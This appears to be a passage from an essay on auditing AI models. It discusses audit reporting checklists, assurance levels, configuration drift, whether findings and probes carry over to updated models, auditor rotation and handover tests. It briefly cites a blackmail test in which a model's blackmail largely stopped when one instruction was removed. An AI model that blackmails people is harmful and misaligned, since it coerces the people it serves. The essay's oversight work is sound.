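*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard checklist to accompany an audit. The checklist covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and time they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also includes the exact version of the system, anything the auditors left out, and obsolescence criteria, meaning the changes that would make the results out of date.

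Researchers used a checklist to score 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. Each item scored 0 if it was missing, 1 if the information was minimal and 2 if it was comprehensive. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors evaluated, 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid them. No report gave criteria for when it would become obsolete. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report could earn full marks for review by admitting that there had been none and explaining why. Newer reports may score higher.

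The checklist has no question about rejected explanations or about what a successor should try next. It leaves most details of method to other standards, so an auditor could answer every question without explaining how they came to suspect district.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, mainly covers the conditions of the audit. Bodkin and colleagues quote its aim of supporting "a baseline level of independence, access, and transparency". Evaluators use it to show who they are, what they covered, and what limits they faced on access and publication. They also have to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. These disclosures help a successor decide how far to trust the earlier conclusions. But an auditor working under excellent conditions can still leave poor notes, and AEF-1 doesn't seem designed to prevent that.

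*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit of a leading AI company.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, plus some internal information | Most of what the company tells them |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, and interviews across departments | That their samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
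| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade them |

It estimates, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more, and the upper levels cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 it considered only level 1 achievable immediately.

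At every level, the report should state its scope and exclusions, assurance level, conclusions and any reservations, reasoning, and recommendations. Where confidentiality allows, it should also include detailed documentation. Another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to reproduce the key steps and reach similar conclusions.

Of the three proposals, this one comes closest to what a successor needs. But a successor could rerun the lender's 200 conversations, get 60 and 10 again, and still not know why the auditor varied the district or what to try on the next model. The list of contents omits rejected explanations, although a conscientious auditor might include them under reasoning.

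Participants in a discussion reported by the UK AI Security Institute thought report templates could be useful but left open how flexible they should be. It would help if any template left a page or two for the auditor to write freely about what surprised them and what they would do with another month.

### How findings go out of date

An audit can become misleading within days or weeks, even if the weights stay the same. The developer may rewrite the system prompt, loosen a filter, give the model a new tool or send some users to a different model. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this configuration drift. Such changes can greatly alter the model's behavior. Removing one instruction from the blackmail test, for example, prevented most of the blackmail.

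It therefore recommends attaching conditions to each finding, such as the model version and safety settings, and downgrading the finding automatically if they change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and again after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as settings and the behaviour of the live service.

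Nobody has yet agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit. If every change invalidated every finding, a product updated weekly would rarely have valid findings. Auditors would miss most configuration drift if only a new model triggered an audit.

### What carries over between versions

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, about the same as guessing. The share of its programs that ran without editing also fell, from 52 to 10 per cent, but this was because the June version put formatting marks around its code and the test tried to run those too. An auditor who repeats a test can therefore detect a change but misjudge what changed.

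Explanations of a model's behavior may last longer than measurements of how often it occurs, but they can be incomplete. For example, OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality explained many of the earlier mentions of goblins, but not their return in GPT-5.5.

The evidence is mixed on whether sparse autoencoders still work after a model is fine-tuned. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane et al., 2024) reports that autoencoders trained on pretrained models reconstructed the chat versions' activations well for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, but not for Gemma 2B. Even a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the old feature labels are still right, since fine-tuning could have given a feature a new role. If the developer trains a new model from random weights, the labels don't carry over, because feature 512 in one model has no connection with feature 512 in the other.

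A probe can fail even though the information it looks for is still there. The earlier probe for southern customers had weights (2, −1) and a constant of −2.5. It gave a southern message with activations (2.9, 0.8) a score of 2.5, or 92 per cent. Suppose an update shifts all activations by (−1, 1). The same message now has activations (1.9, 1.8), and its score is

$2 \times 1.9 - 1.8 - 2.5 = -0.5$

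This converts to 38 per cent, so the probe now classifies the customer as a northerner. Every other message's score has also fallen by 3, so southerners still score higher than northerners, and raising the constant to 0.5 repairs the probe completely. Real updates rarely change activations this uniformly, but an auditor who keeps a few hundred messages with known answers can check in minutes whether an old probe still works.

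### Deciding what to retest

Few auditors can repeat everything after each update. If each finding lists its conditions, a successor can decide what to repeat as follows.

1. Compare the new version with the recorded one, including its weights, system prompt, tools, filters and settings.
2. Mark every finding that depends on something that changed as "unconfirmed". New weights affect all findings about behaviour or internals, while a new tool mostly affects tasks in which the model could use it.
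3. Check the grader and any probes on examples with known answers.
4. Rerun a few of the original prompts for each unconfirmed finding.
5. Fully retest the findings whose results moved, and the most serious ones even if they didn't.
6. Retest a few findings chosen at random from those nobody marked, in case the lists of conditions are wrong.

The quick check in step 4 detects only large changes. The lender's chatbot recommended the expensive loan in 60 of 100 replies to southerners. If the successor collects 20 new replies, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 12 percentage points, so the rate would have to change by about 24 points to be distinguishable from chance.

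When there isn't time to retest every serious finding, a rough score can help with the order:

$\text{priority} = \frac{p \times h}{c}$

Here $p$ is the chance that the finding no longer holds, $h$ is the harm from wrongly relying on it, and $c$ is the number of days the test takes. Suppose the regional finding has a 50 per cent chance of being out of date, the harm is 4, and the test takes one day. Its priority is 2. An earlier test also found that the chatbot never asks customers for their passwords. That finding has only a 5 per cent chance of having changed, but the harm would be 100 and the test takes two days, so its priority is 2.5 and it comes first. These numbers are guesses, but writing them down lets a successor dispute them.

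### When auditors change

Auditors who stay for years may grow too close to the company or too attached to their own conclusions. New ones are more independent but know less. Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for decades, and researchers have data on thousands of their audits, though the comparison is only an analogy.

American rules make the lead partner on a listed company's audit step down after five years, but the accounting firm can stay. EU rules generally make listed companies change firms after ten years, though some extensions are allowed.

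Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, compared clients of the six largest audit firms, matched by industry and size. They judged quality partly by unexpected accruals. Accruals are entries for money earned or owed but not yet paid, and managers can use them to make profits look better. Reports were worse when the firm had audited the client for two or three years than for four to eight, and the researchers found no decline after nine years or more. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002), in *Auditor Tenure and Audit Reporting Failures*, studied companies that went bankrupt between 1996 and 1998 and found that auditors had more often failed to warn of the danger when they were in their early years with the client.

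Inexperience may not be the reason, because a company in trouble may change auditors in the hope of finding a more lenient one, and its reports would then look worse whoever audited them. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) largely avoids this problem by studying partners in China who had to leave because of a time limit. Auditors there corrected companies' draft accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first.

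These results are compatible if new auditors do well when they inherit a firm's files and colleagues, and badly when they start without them. The increase in the departing partner's last year also suggests that people work more carefully when they know someone else will soon look at the same accounts.

The analogy has limits. Accounts follow common rules, so an experienced accountant understands much of a new client's books on the first day. Auditors of language models have no such rules to rely on, so they might lose more when a colleague leaves. But models change so quickly that much of the departing auditor's knowledge would soon be out of date anyway.

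*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing organisations and AI companies, but its level 3 audits have a lead auditor who stays for several years. Staggering departures is one way to get some of the benefits of both turnover and continuity. In a team of three where each person serves three years and one leaves every year, two people always know the model. The newcomer can first work through a live problem with the person who is leaving, as Naur recommended. An occasional review by a separate team would help catch assumptions that all three have come to share.

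AI auditors could also borrow two rules from American financial auditing. Working papers must be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand, and a new auditor must ask the old one about disagreements with management. An AI developer could agree to both rules when it signs the first contract, before the audit has produced any embarrassing findings.

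### A handover test

The departing auditor can test whether the file conveys what they know. For the lender's chatbot, they write 40 customer messages and run each one 20 times. They keep only messages with clear results, where the chatbot recommends the expensive loan in at least 16 of the 20 replies or in at most 4. Half the cases should be of each kind, so that no one can score well by always giving the same answer. The auditor seals the cases and leaves them out of the file. One successor then predicts the results after reading the file, and another predicts them without reading it.

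Suppose they get 31 and 24 right. Guessing would give about 20, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the successor without the file may have known nothing useful. The file seems to be worth 7 cases, or 17.5 percentage points. If the two sets of predictions were independent, the standard error would be

$\sqrt{\frac{0.775 \times 0.225}{40} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{40}} \approx 0.10$

The 95 per cent interval then runs from about −2 to 37 points, which includes no benefit at all.

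Both successors saw the same cases, so the auditor can learn more from their individual answers than from the totals alone. The table shows two ways of getting the same totals.

| | Right only with the file | Right only without it | Chance of a split this uneven if the file made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pattern | 7 | 0 | 1.6% |
| Second pattern | 12 | 5 | 14% |

The first pattern is fairly good evidence of a difference between the two successors, and the second is weak evidence. Recording only the totals loses this information.

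But even the first pattern doesn't show that the file caused the difference, because the successor who read it may be better at predicting chatbots in general, and testing more cases would not rule that out. If the departing auditor has files on two models, each successor can read a different file and then predict both models. A successor's greater general skill would then improve predictions made both with and without the relevant file. Having several successors read each file would be better still, though few organisations can spare that many people.

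The cases also cover only what the departing auditor already knew. A successor could get all 40 right with the rule "southerners get the expensive loan" and have no idea what causes it. To test whether the successor understands the cause, some cases should require predicting what would happen after a change, such as suppressing the feature that tracks district. The departing auditor should also include situations the file doesn't describe, because a successor can answer the others by looking up similar examples. If the lender updates the chatbot before the test, someone has to run all the cases again before scoring the predictions.

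### When an AI agent did the investigating

An AI agent may have designed the tests, read the replies and written most of the report. It usually keeps no memory from one run to the next, and its developer may withdraw the model it runs on. The file should therefore include the agent's exact version, instructions and tools, and complete transcripts of its work, as it does for the model under audit.

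The successor may need a new agent to read all this. Bodkin and colleagues quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, roon, who wrote that staff now have to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first one produced. If the second agent misreads the first one's output, a person who has read neither agent's output is unlikely to notice.

The handover test can help show who understands the model. Suppose the person who signed the report scores 24 without help, while a new agent with the file scores 31. The file may well be good, but the person has shown little sign of understanding the model. That might be acceptable if the aim is only to predict the chatbot's replies. It is a bigger problem when the lender disputes the finding or someone has to decide whether the evidence justifies withdrawing the chatbot, because the person responsible can only repeat what the agent wrote.

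Making one person accountable for the findings may help. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings. Before signing, the accountable person could choose the few most important claims and, without the agent's help, trace each one from the raw replies to the conclusion. For the lender, this would mean reading the 200 conversations, which might take a day.
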